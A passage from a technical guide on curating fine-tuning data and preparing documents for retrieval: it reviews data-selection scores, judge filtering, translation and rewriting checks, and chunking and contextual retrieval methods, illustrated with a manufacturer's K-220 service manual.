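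Other methods change the training procedure. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested one from earlier that year. The model writes an answer during training, and a copy of it that can see the reference answer supplies the target probability of each token. Models trained this way mostly kept old skills better than those given ordinary fine-tuning, but they learned new tasks less well. Llama-3.1-8B's score on tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1% with this method and rose from 52.6% to 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

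Zhu and colleagues' own method keeps the reference answer as the training text and takes only the probabilities from the copy. It scored 67.0% on the same task, and across four tasks it beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Its effect on old skills was smaller but usually positive. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead penalises changes in the model's output, and reports 0.91 on held-out facts, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for methods that constrain the weights.

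A team that controls its training code should consider these last two methods for safety instructions, because they keep the approved wording in the training data. If the team uses a hosted fine-tuning service that accepts only a file of examples, restating is the practical option. Either way, the team should test a few unrelated skills before and after training.

### Translation

Translation can change parts of an example that should stay as they are. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B to translate OpenHermes into Danish while preserving speaker roles, code, formulas, labels and structured output. A program that expects the label "yes" will break if the label is translated to "ja". They used the same model to audit each translation. Whenever they repaired an English answer, they translated the new version and replaced the Danish one, so the two versions still matched.

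Mimir had the highest Danish average among the compared models of up to 9 billion parameters. This is little evidence about the effect of the translation step, because the translated conversations made up only 1.3% of the training tokens and no experiment tested training without them.

A manufacturer translating its tickets could replace valve names, part numbers and field names with placeholders, translate the rest and put the originals back. A script can check that each placeholder appears exactly once in the translation. Numbers need their own rule, since 0.5 bar is written "0,5 bar" in Danish.

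### A good rewrite and a bad one

Suppose the K-220 manual has this passage:

> 8.1 Belt noise. Squealing at start-up usually means a slack belt. The belt should have 12 mm of play at mid-span, or 10 mm with the wide pulley. If the noise continues after adjustment, the bearing may be worn.

| Field | Original ticket | Good rewrite | Bad rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "k220 belt screams when i fire it up, wide pulley" | unchanged | "How do I correct a belt problem on the K-220?" |
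| Answer | "prob slack. 10mm play. still screaming, maybe bearing" | "The belt is probably slack. Set 10 mm of play at mid-span. If it still squeals, the bearing may be worn." | "The belt is slack. Set 12 mm of play at mid-span. If the problem continues, replace the bearing." |
| Label | noise | noise | noise |

The bad version reads well, but it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The rewritten question left out the wide pulley, so the answer gave the standard figure. Yang, Pang and colleagues guard against such errors in maths by comparing the original and rewritten final answers and keeping the original if they differ. The manufacturer can do the same with numbers, units and part names. Checking the new answer only against the passage would miss this error, because the passage also contains 12 mm. If the old answer might be wrong, a person should resolve the mismatch.

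Li and colleagues instead keep the original answer when its embedding is too far from that of the rewrite. This can catch a rewrite that goes off topic, but it would probably miss a change from "10 mm" to "12 mm" in an otherwise similar sentence.

The bad answer also drops "probably" and turns a statement that the bearing may be worn into an instruction to replace it. A script can count words such as "usually", "may", "unless" and "only" before and after rewriting, and flag any record that loses one. A second model can then compare how certain the two versions are.

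Less common usages such as "screams" and "fire it up" also disappear, because a model tends to choose the more usual expression. Self-distillation encourages this by design. Across thousands of records, these losses reduce variety. Technicians will go on typing the old words, so it is safest to rewrite only the answers. If the questions do need editing, the team can list the terms that occur in several tickets and check that they still occur afterwards.

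The label "noise" fitted the original question but not the rewritten one, which has no reference to sound. A classifier trained on that pair would learn a false connection. To find such cases, a model can label the rewritten question without seeing the old label. If the two labels differ, someone should restore the missing detail or change the label.

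## Scoring and selecting examples

Suppose the manufacturer now has 50,000 generated and rewritten question-answer pairs, some of them bad. The team can repair many of the bad ones, as with the support tickets, but it has to find them first. It may also want to train on only some of the rest. Both decisions usually depend on a score, which can come from a judge that reads the example or from the target model's behaviour. A selection score is useful only if the examples it selects produce a better model than a random sample of the same size, and many published scores fail that test.

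### Rubric, scale and threshold

A judge needs a scale, a threshold and a rubric that defines a good example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used very simple ones in *AlpaGasus*. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, with the number on the first line and an explanation below it. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5.

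Models trained on this subset beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test instructions, with GPT-4 comparing the answers. Three human raters also preferred the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the subset, choosing it on 63 of 160 prompts and the model trained on all of Alpaca on 33. A random subset of the same size is a fairer baseline, and the filtered examples beat it on all four benchmarks at both model sizes, by between 0.15 and 1.87 points. The full data set still gave the best scores on MMLU.

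Lowering the threshold to 4.0 raised the number of examples to about 39,000, and the resulting model was only about as good as one trained on the full dataset. More than half of Alpaca therefore scored at least 4.0 but less than 4.5, so a threshold in that range separates examples that the judge scored almost the same.

For a team with manuals, the rubric's more serious limit was that ChatGPT had no source text and could rate accuracy only from what it had learned in training. An answer of 12 Nm for the K-220's cover bolts looks reasonable without the manual, which gives 9 Nm. The manufacturer's judge should receive the manual passage, and its rubric can reuse the points from the grounding check for generated pairs.

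*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested several other choices. Finer scales often gave better training results, although they didn't consistently make the judgments more accurate. Having the judge write its critique before the score helped on some measures and hurt on others, even though a critique written afterwards can't affect the score. Batching judgments to save calls generally made both the judgments and the trained models worse.

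Coarse scores also produce ties, which matter when a team generates several answers to a question and keeps the best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Choosing the judge's top-rated answers captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. That correlation mostly reflected differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, it was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs. In a test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

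### DEITA

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores when it rated them one at a time. Their system, DEITA, instead has ChatGPT compare versions of the same example. ChatGPT improved the response in each of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times in succession, then ranked and scored all six versions in one prompt, which makes small differences easier to detect. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these quality scores and used it to score the whole pool. They built a complexity scorer the same way, but made the instructions progressively harder instead of improving the responses. DEITA then goes through the examples from highest to lowest score and skips any that are too similar to those already selected.

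The team tested each scorer separately by using it to choose 6,000 examples from a strong pool of 300,000 and a weaker, more repetitive pool of 100,000. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Selection method | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's direct quality rating (50,000 candidates) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
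| DEITA's quality scorer (50,000 candidates) | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality scorer (whole pool) | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity scorer (whole pool) | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |

The direct rating, which resembles the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random selection in both pools. DEITA's scorers did better, but taking the longest responses nearly matched the quality scorer in the weak pool. The grading may partly explain this, because judges that evaluate finished models can favour long answers.

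### What a filter throws away

Suppose 10% of the manufacturer's pairs are bad. At the chosen threshold, the judge rejects 80% of the bad pairs and 15% of the good ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10% |
| Kept | 38,250 | 1,000 | 39,250 | 2.5% |
| Discarded | 6,750 | 4,000 | 10,750 | 37% |

The filter reduces the share of bad pairs to about a quarter of what it was. But 63% of what it discards was good, because the pool started with nine good pairs for every bad one and even a modest error rate on the good ones adds up. If b is the share of bad pairs at the start, c the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of good pairs that it rejects, the share of bad pairs among those kept is

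b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The same judge gives very different results on cleaner and dirtier pools.

| Bad pairs at the start | Pairs kept | Bad share of kept pairs | Good share of discarded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41,850 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 39,250 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 30% | 32,750 | 9.2% | 30% |

On the cleanest pool, the team would discard 7,350 good pairs to remove 800 bad ones. On the dirtiest pool, about one in eleven of the remaining pairs would still be bad. A different judge whose errors were independent of the first's could reduce the 1,000 bad pairs in the original case to 200, but it would also discard another 5,700 or so good ones. Running the same judge twice would help much less, since it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

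The 6,750 good pairs are also unlikely to be a random sample. A judge might reject blunt answers or pairs about unusual machines more often, so the assistant could lose most of its examples about one old compressor. The team should compare rejection rates by machine and read about 100 rejected pairs. If about 60 are fine, the team can loosen the threshold or repair the rejects instead of deleting them. Checking the kept pairs takes more work, because only two or three in every 100 would be bad.

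### Correcting the judge's scores

The team can also try to estimate the judge's errors without labelling anything. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) introduced a method for this called DS², which uses a score transition matrix. For each true score, this table shows how likely the judge is to give each possible score. For a perfect judge, the table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

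Nobody knows the true scores, so DS² assumes that neighbours, meaning examples with very similar embeddings, have the same true score. In a simplified case, a judge labels examples only "good" or "bad" and is wrong with probability e in either case. Two neighbours with the same true label then get matching labels with probability (1 − e)² + e². If neighbours match 82% of the time, e is 10%. With more scores and unequal error rates, pairs no longer give enough information, so the method also uses score patterns across three neighbours. Yang and colleagues used this procedure to find and correct misrated examples before rebuilding the low-scoring ones.

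The assumption that similar examples deserve similar scores is risky for technical facts. "The cover bolts take 9 Nm" and "The cover bolts take 12 Nm" have nearly the same embedding, but only one is right. If the judge correctly gives the wrong answer a 1 and its neighbours get 5s, the correction could raise the 1. The method seems better suited to vague or off-topic answers, where the assumption is more likely to hold.

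### Signals from the target model

A judge's rating doesn't depend on what the target model can already do. Other scores are meant to measure this, and the simplest uses the loss. But selecting examples with high loss can work badly. When Liu and colleagues chose the responses with the highest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), MT-Bench scores fell to 4.06 and 1.89, far below those from random selection. Most of the chosen examples had very short responses.

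Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) corrects for responses that are hard to predict in any context. It divides the perplexity of the response given the instruction by the perplexity of the response alone. If these are 6 and 10, the score is 0.6. A score just below 1 means the instruction barely helps predict the response, which the method treats as a sign of a hard, informative example. The method discards examples that score 1 or more because the instruction doesn't help at all.

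Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, found that the IFD score can depend on trivial changes in wording. Replacing "average" with "mean" in one arithmetic question made the score drop sharply. Their version ignores response tokens that hardly depend on the instruction and favours examples whose score stays high under small random changes to the embeddings. Using GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, it processed 52,000 examples in about 40 minutes on one GPU. In their comparison, selecting by ordinary IFD or by response length also beat DEITA and DS², which both depend on judges.

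Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, score each example by how much the model's loss on the response rises when the example's nearest neighbour is added to the prompt as a worked example. A large rise supposedly indicates a weakness that training could fix. Training LLaMA2-7B on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples) gave an average of 56.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for the full set.

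A mistake in the data can produce the same signal. If one answer gives the torque for the cover bolts as 12 Nm and its neighbour correctly gives 9 Nm, the neighbour makes the wrong answer less likely. This raises the wrong answer's loss and makes it look like a valuable example.

In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each instruction by how much the model's own answers to it vary. The model writes five answers at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The method turns each answer into a vector of length 1 and calculates the mean vector μ. The spread is D = 1 − |μ|², which is 0 if the five vectors are identical. A second quantity, I, is the share of the variation outside its main direction, so it is higher when the answers differ in several ways. The final score is 0.6D + 0.4I.

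To keep the selection varied, the team sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring ones from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. The score doesn't use the data set's own answer, so it can't detect a wrong torque value. The manufacturer would still need to check each answer against the manual.

### Do scores predict useful data?

DataPrep-Bench's evaluation track tests metrics for scoring whole data sets. For each of six domains, Liang and colleagues collected between 8 and 14 public instruction sets, some from the domain and some unrelated to it. They trained three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on these sets and calculated how strongly each of 18 metrics correlated with the benchmark results. For metrics that score single examples, such as DEITA's, they averaged the scores over each data set.

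Their own metric, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), measures how closely a candidate resembles a proxy, which is a trusted data set from the target domain. An embedding model turns 5,000 examples from each candidate into vectors. The similarity of two vectors is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of these similarities:

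MMD² = average similarity within the candidate + average similarity within the proxy − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.3 and MMD is about 0.55. DAS is the negative of MMD, here about −0.55, so a higher score means a closer match. Two identical collections would score 0. The proxy replaces the benchmark because selecting data by its similarity to the test questions would contaminate the test.

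Averaged over the three models, the correlation between DAS and the results was 0.86 in maths, 0.77 in medicine, 0.72 in science and 0.68 for general text. No other metric was above 0.70 in all three of maths, medicine and science. For several metrics, the correlation changed sign between domains or models, so using them to choose data would sometimes have meant choosing the worse data.

No metric worked well in finance and law. The IFD-based Superfiltering did best in finance but was almost uninformative in maths and science. Liang and colleagues point out that the finance and law pools each had only one data set from the domain and seven from elsewhere. With eight data sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

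The high correlations elsewhere may largely show that DAS can distinguish maths data from chat data, which a person could often do from the data sets' names. Choosing between a careful and a careless set of compressor questions is harder, and the pools contain too few sets from any one specialised domain to test whether DAS can do it. DAS also relies on embeddings, so it would be little help in finding wrong figures.

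In *Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026), Pandia, Misra and Ettinger tested five difficulty scores for choosing examples within a data set. The scores were based on perplexity, the model's confidence in the right answer, changes in that confidence during training, changes in the gradients, and how much the question helps in predicting the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice data sets. Random selection often matched or beat the difficulty scores. Four of the five scores also require training on the full data set first, and one requires it twice, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to save compute.

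Pandia and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. They grouped the examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's distribution across the clusters differed from the full data's. Random subsets always matched best, and the correlation between mismatch and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. However, these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A 75% sample will resemble the full data more than a 1% sample does, and it also gives the model more to learn from, so size may explain part of the correlation.

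They then tested coverage directly by dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted and picking one example at random from each. This did about as well as random selection on the three multiple-choice data sets. It did better than random selection on a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task, winning 11 comparisons, losing three and tying one across three benchmarks and five subset sizes. Using perplexity to choose the hardest examples in each cluster did not improve the results.

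Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (October 2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple metrics: total length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. For each metric, they divided the data into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens. They trained two models on each bin from two data sets, for a total of 48 runs. The length ratio was the best and most consistent predictor of low perplexity on validation data. Differences in how a judge graded the quality of the generated answers were much less clear.

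The result arises because most of the learning signal comes from predicting the response. Of a million training tokens, 500,000 belong to responses at a ratio of 1, but only about 91,000 do at a ratio of 0.1. The high bin therefore contains far more to learn from at the same total length. The experiment used one random seed and 10% samples, and it covered only the early stage of training. Necula and colleagues warn against using any single metric as a universal filter. A filter based on this ratio would throw out "9 Nm", even though it is a complete answer to a question about bolt torque.

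Pandia and colleagues tested signals from the target model, and Necula and colleagues tested properties of the text, using a judge only to evaluate the results, so neither experiment directly tests a judge's quality rating. Experiments that compare such ratings with random selection have mixed results. AlpaGasus narrowly beat random selection in its own experiments, but ChatGPT's direct rating did worse than random selection in DEITA's experiments. In the reconstruction experiment described earlier, AlpaGasus lost to random selection on two of three target models, though it could choose only from low-scoring examples. The judges in these tests were old or small by current standards, and they rated general instructions without a source to check. A current model that compares each answer with its passage has an easier task and would probably do better.

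### Where selection does help

Li and colleagues make the best case for selecting examples without a judge. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three data sets, trained two models and averaged the results over five random seeds. SelectIT, one of the methods they compared, derives a quality rating from the target model itself.

| Training data | Llama 3: Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3: WizardLM | Llama 3: CoT | Qwen2.5: Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5: WizardLM | Qwen2.5: CoT |
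|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data set | 47.2 | 49.6 | 40.2 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Random | 46.1 | 48.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| SelectIT | 45.4 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| Best other selector | 49.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Answer divergence | 50.9 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 62.7 |

Selecting examples by answer divergence beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points. SelectIT did worse than random selection in all six cases. On Qwen2.5, even random selection beat the full data set every time, so beating the full data set doesn't prove that a selection method works.

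The gains also depend heavily on the settings. With Llama 3 and Alpaca-GPT4, answer divergence scored 50.9 with 1,000 clusters but 45.2 with 200 and 45.9 with 2,000. Raising the temperature from 1.4 to 2.0 reduced the score to 42.9. Five of the seven alternative settings for the temperature, the clusters and the two parts of the divergence score did worse than random selection. A team applying the method to a different kind of data can't assume that the published settings will work.

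Selection can also happen during training. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) describes FROST, which filters synthetic examples by comparing their gradients with those of real examples. A small training step on synthetic data reduces the loss on real data roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning from the synthetic example should also help with the real task. FROST keeps a running average of the real gradient and scores the examples in each synthetic batch against it. If the batch's average score is moderate compared with recent scores, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes the examples with outlying scores.

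In September, Wu and colleagues tested FROST, a filter for synthetic data, on a model that turns questions into database queries, using 8,659 real examples and 34,636 synthetic ones. Accuracy was 57.1% with real data alone and 64.8% with all the synthetic data added. Using FROST to remove 20.4% of the synthetic examples raised it to 65.7%, while removing the same share at random gave 64.1%. Most of the improvement came from adding synthetic data, and filtering it added less than a point. The filter made a bigger difference for an advertising model at Meta, where unfiltered synthetic data increased the prediction error by 0.211% and filtered data reduced it by 0.096%. The synthetic labels there were educated guesses about which advert had led to a purchase, so they contained more noise.

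The manufacturer could use its support staff's best replies as the real data, provided it controls the training code.

Other methods select data using a small set of examples from the target task. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a selector on 50,000 examples and applies it to a pool of 197,000. On maths and coding, the selected data beat random selection by an average of 4.92 points. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports only a small gain over random selection when the pool and the target data came from the same collection.

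The choice of score also influences which skills improve. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), IFD beat DEITA on a test of open-ended answers but lost to it on a test of reasoning.

### When to pay for a judge

For 50,000 pairs, the model calls cost little, even with the source passages in the prompt. The bigger drawbacks are that the judge rejects some good examples and that people have to spend time checking its decisions.

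A judge is worth using when many examples are bad and its prompt contains the evidence needed to recognise them. Pairs generated from manuals qualify, because the judge can compare each answer with its source passage. A judge is also worth using when a single wrong answer could damage a machine, even if bad pairs are rare. If they are rare, a person or a second model should review the rejects, since nearly all of them may be good. There is much less evidence that a vague request to rate quality from 0 to 5 helps.

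Once the wrong answers are removed, the team may not need to select any further, because training a small target model on all 39,250 remaining pairs takes only a few GPU-hours. If the team wants a smaller set, random sampling is a sound default for pairs that all come from similar manuals. Sampling by cluster is better for a mixture of manuals, tickets and general instructions, because a plain random sample could leave the smallest group with very few examples. Cluster sampling requires one pass through an embedding model and no judge.

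The team should test any more elaborate score against random selection before adopting it. They can train one copy of the target model on 10,000 examples chosen by the score and two or three other copies on random sets of the same size, then compare the copies on real technicians' questions. If the copy trained on the scored examples doesn't beat the random ones by more than the random ones differ from each other, the team should drop the score.

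## Preparing documents for retrieval

The manufacturer has to decide what to store in its search index for the retriever to compare with a technician's question. The simplest index holds only the text of each chunk, and it can fail in several ways. A badly placed cut can separate a rule from its exception, as with the draining interval in section 9.2 of the K-220 manual. That section never names the K-220, and other manuals probably contain almost the same wording, so the retriever may return a section from the wrong manual. A technician may type "white sludge" where the manual has "milky water". The answer to "What should we do differently at a dusty site?" may be spread across six sections.

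A processing model can prepare for each of these failures before anyone asks a question.

| Preparation | What goes into the index | Failure it addresses | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-placed boundaries | the original text, cut where a model finds a change of topic | a chunk contains half a rule | about one per boundary |
| Document summary | one short summary of the document before each of its chunks | the retriever returns a similar passage from the wrong document | one per document |
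| Contextual retrieval | a sentence or two placing the chunk in its document, then the chunk | the chunk makes little sense alone | one per chunk, each with the whole document |
| Enrichment | a title, summary, keywords and likely questions, then the chunk | the question and the chunk use different words | one per chunk |
| Summary tree (RAPTOR) | the chunks, and summaries of groups of chunks | the answer lies in many parts of a document | fewer than one per chunk |
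| Entity graph (GraphRAG) | things named in the text, relations between them, and summaries of connected groups | the answer depends on links across the collection | at least one per chunk |

How much this preparation helps depends on the retriever. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding "V3" or a part number, but it won't match "sludge" to "milky". An embedding model can match the two, though it may miss an exact code. A hybrid retriever merges the keyword and embedding rankings. Some systems add a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each of the top candidates and reorders them.

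### Where to cut

LumberChunker, a 2024 method, gives a language model a run of paragraphs and has it choose where the topic changes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, tested it on 3,000 questions about 100 classic books, where the retriever had to find the right passage within one book. LumberChunker scored 0.595 on a measure that rewards ranking the passage near the top, compared with 0.488 for cutting at every paragraph. Chunk size may explain part of this lead, because any overlap with the right passage counted as a hit and a longer chunk is more likely to overlap. When the task was to find the right document in a collection, simple cuts did better than the model's. But one of the six collections, SciFact, consists of abstracts of about 200 words, which leave little to cut.

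Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, stripped the headings from 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers and had Gemma 4 26B divide each document into titled sections. To control for chunk size, they compared chunks cut at those section boundaries with fixed windows of the same average length. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a retriever covers the evidence earlier.

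| Indexed text | Wikipedia | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed windows with model-written context | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Chunks cut at the model's sections | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| The same chunks with a heading path from another document | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| The same chunks with their own heading path | 0.413 | 0.125 |

Better chunk boundaries gave the largest gain. Adding the heading path (the document's title and the section titles above the chunk) gave a small further gain. Borrowed paths, used as a placebo, didn't help, so the benefit comes from what the path contains and not just from the extra text in the embedding. Model-written context improved the fixed windows, but by less than moving the boundaries did. All the differences are small, and the experiment didn't test whether they improve answers.

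The original headings scored 0.013 higher than the model's on Wikipedia, and the two scored the same on the research papers. The manufacturer's manuals have numbered headings, so a script can split them at the headings without calling a model. A model is useful for the manuals whose headings the parser lost, and it needs only about one call per document. Its output needs checking, because Kuehlkamp and colleagues' software had to repair the sections proposed for 116 of the 200 articles. The sections should cover every paragraph exactly once.

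Methods that need more computation look no better in very large collections. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on up to 6 million documents. In a typical test on a million web documents, fixed windows found 57.1% of the relevant documents within the top 100 results. Cutting wherever the embeddings of neighbouring sentences diverged found 48.0%, and indexing a summary instead of each document found 51.8%. Putting the document's title before each chunk, which requires no model, found 57.3%.

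### Which document a chunk comes from

Contextual retrieval gives each chunk more background than a title can. A model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes 50 to 100 tokens that explain where the chunk fits in the document. For section 9.2 it might write "From the K-220 service manual, on draining condensate from the receiver tank and recognising oil in the water." The pipeline puts this text before the chunk in both the embedding index and the BM25 index.

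Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* presented the method in 2024, with tests on code, fiction and scientific papers. With plain embeddings, 5.7% of the relevant material was missing from the top 20 results. Adding context reduced this to 3.7%, then adding a BM25 index with the same context reduced it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%. Anthropic, which sells the models that write the context, describes the total drop as a 67% reduction, but only the first step isolates the effect of the context. BM25 and reranking also help without the context, and the headline figures don't include a system that uses either of them without it.

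A much smaller addition can be enough when documents closely resemble each other. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how many of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong document. In a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, over 95% did, because the agreements differ in little more than names and dates. They then had GPT-4o mini summarise each document in about 150 characters and added the summary to the start of every chunk from that document. Across four kinds of legal document, this roughly halved the share of chunks from the wrong document, and the retriever also found more of the right text.

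One question was whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity let the recipient develop similar information independently. Without summaries, the top result was the title of another company's agreement, but adding them made the top result the relevant clause of the Evelozcity agreement. Two legal experts also designed a prompt for more detailed summaries, covering points such as duration and governing law. For this question, the detailed summaries led to the Evelozcity agreement's opening boilerplate instead of the clause, and in general they did no better than the simple ones. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a dense summary may obscure the chunk's own content when a small embedding model has to compress both into one list of numbers.

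The study didn't compare the summaries with a title that could be added without a language model. The question and the document's file name both included "Evelozcity", so a script that copied the file name into each chunk might have had much of the same effect.

### Enrichment against free headings

In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) made that kind of comparison for enrichment and contextual retrieval. Mangla published a plan on 6 October 2026, about a minute before building the first index. The plan fixed the hypotheses, measures, main retriever and the margins within which two methods would count as equivalent. A pilot study had informed these choices, but Mangla did not reuse its questions.

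The control used no language model and put the section path before each chunk, as in "9 Maintenance > 9.2 Condensate". For enrichment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a title, a summary, five to eight keywords and two or three questions for each chunk. The same model wrote the context for contextual retrieval. All three methods used the same chunks, cut at headings, so only the added text differed.

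The test used 951 questions from Qasper, which covered 300 research papers, and 235 Stack Overflow questions from FreshStack, a benchmark built on software documentation. For Qasper, the score is the percentage of evidence paragraphs that the retriever found within the first 512 tokens of results. For FreshStack, it is the percentage of the first 1,024 tokens that came from relevant passages. Generated text didn't count towards either score, so it could help only by improving the ranking.

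| Retriever | Qasper: free path | Qasper: enrichment | Qasper: contextual retrieval | FreshStack: free path | FreshStack: enrichment | FreshStack: contextual retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.9 | 38.6 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 23.0 |
| Older embedding model (nomic) | 47.8 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 26.9 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| Hybrid of these two (main test) | 42.7 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
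| Stronger embedding model (qwen3) | 53.6 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 35.4 |
| Hybrid with a reranker | 54.5 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 34.0 |

In the main test, enrichment scored 5.5 points higher than the free path on Qasper. Its gain of 2.7 points on FreshStack was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With the stronger embedding model or the reranker, enrichment had no detectable effect on either data set. On Qasper, the differences were 1.5 points (95% interval −1.0 to 3.9) and 0.4 points (−1.7 to 2.5), respectively. These intervals rule out another gain of 5.5 points but not a small one. The equivalence margin on Qasper was 5 points, nearly as large as the gain in the main test.

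With the hybrid retriever, enrichment matched contextual retrieval by the same standard, although contextual retrieval used 5.8 times as many input tokens on Qasper and 8.7 times as many on FreshStack.

The gain disappeared partly because enrichment had been making up for a poor hybrid. With the free path, the older embedding model scored 47.8 on Qasper by itself, but combining it with BM25 lowered the score to 42.7. The hybrid scored each chunk by adding 1/(60 + r) from each ranking, where r is the chunk's position. A chunk ranked first by embeddings and 40th by BM25 gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264, which is less than the 0.0286 for a chunk ranked tenth by both. A weak keyword ranking can therefore push down the embedding model's top chunk. Enrichment improved the keyword ranking, so adding BM25 lowered the score less.

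The rest of the gain seems to come mostly from vocabulary. Qasper's question writers had seen only each paper's title and abstract, so they often used words that the relevant paragraph lacks. The generated text supplied such a word for 20% of the questions. These questions gained 24.4 points under BM25, compared with 3.2 for questions whose missing words it didn't supply. FreshStack showed no clear difference of this kind, possibly because the developers who asked its questions already knew the documented software's terms.

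Mangla advises upgrading the retriever first. The free path with the stronger embedding model beat enrichment with the hybrid by 5.5 points on Qasper and 3.8 on FreshStack, though the plan didn't include this comparison. A larger processing model may still help. With text from a 120-billion-parameter model, the best result on Qasper was 57.0, compared with 54.5 for the best free configuration, but Mangla chose both after seeing the scores.

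Better retrieval also had little effect on the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 on Qasper with enrichment and 37.6 with the free path. Enrichment changed how much evidence the retriever found for only 29% of the questions.

Mangla also had to withdraw an earlier evaluation of the same software, which appeared in the first two versions of the paper. The pipeline had generated titles, summaries and questions, but the program embedded only the chunk text, so none of the generated text reached the index. The error was hard to notice because the scores looked like ordinary results. A team can catch this error by searching for a word that occurs only in a chunk's generated text and checking that the chunk comes back.

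The findings apply to different collections. On Qasper, Mangla searched one paper at a time, so the retriever couldn't return a chunk from the wrong document. The lack of a gain there doesn't show that document context wouldn't help in a search across hundreds of near-identical agreements. Reuter and colleagues tested that kind of search, but with an embedding model and no reranker. Anthropic's result is most relevant to chunks that make little sense alone and have no informative headings, such as pages from letters or meeting transcripts.

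The manufacturer's manuals have good headings but are as similar to each other as the agreements are, so each chunk should begin with its manual's title, revision and headings, such as "K-220 service manual, Rev. C > 9 Maintenance > 9.2 Condensate". The cleaning script has already copied the model number and revision into fields, so the search page can also let technicians select their machine and exclude every other manual. After that, the team should try a stronger embedding model or a reranker, and add enrichment only if it still helps on real questions. Enrichment is most likely to help if BM25 strongly influences the ranking and technicians use different words from the manual.

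Generated text can also cause the retrieval errors it is meant to prevent. If the language model writes "K-200" in the context it adds to a chunk about the K-220, a search about the K-200 may return that chunk. A script can catch such errors by comparing every model number in the generated text with the one stored for the manual.

### What the extra text costs

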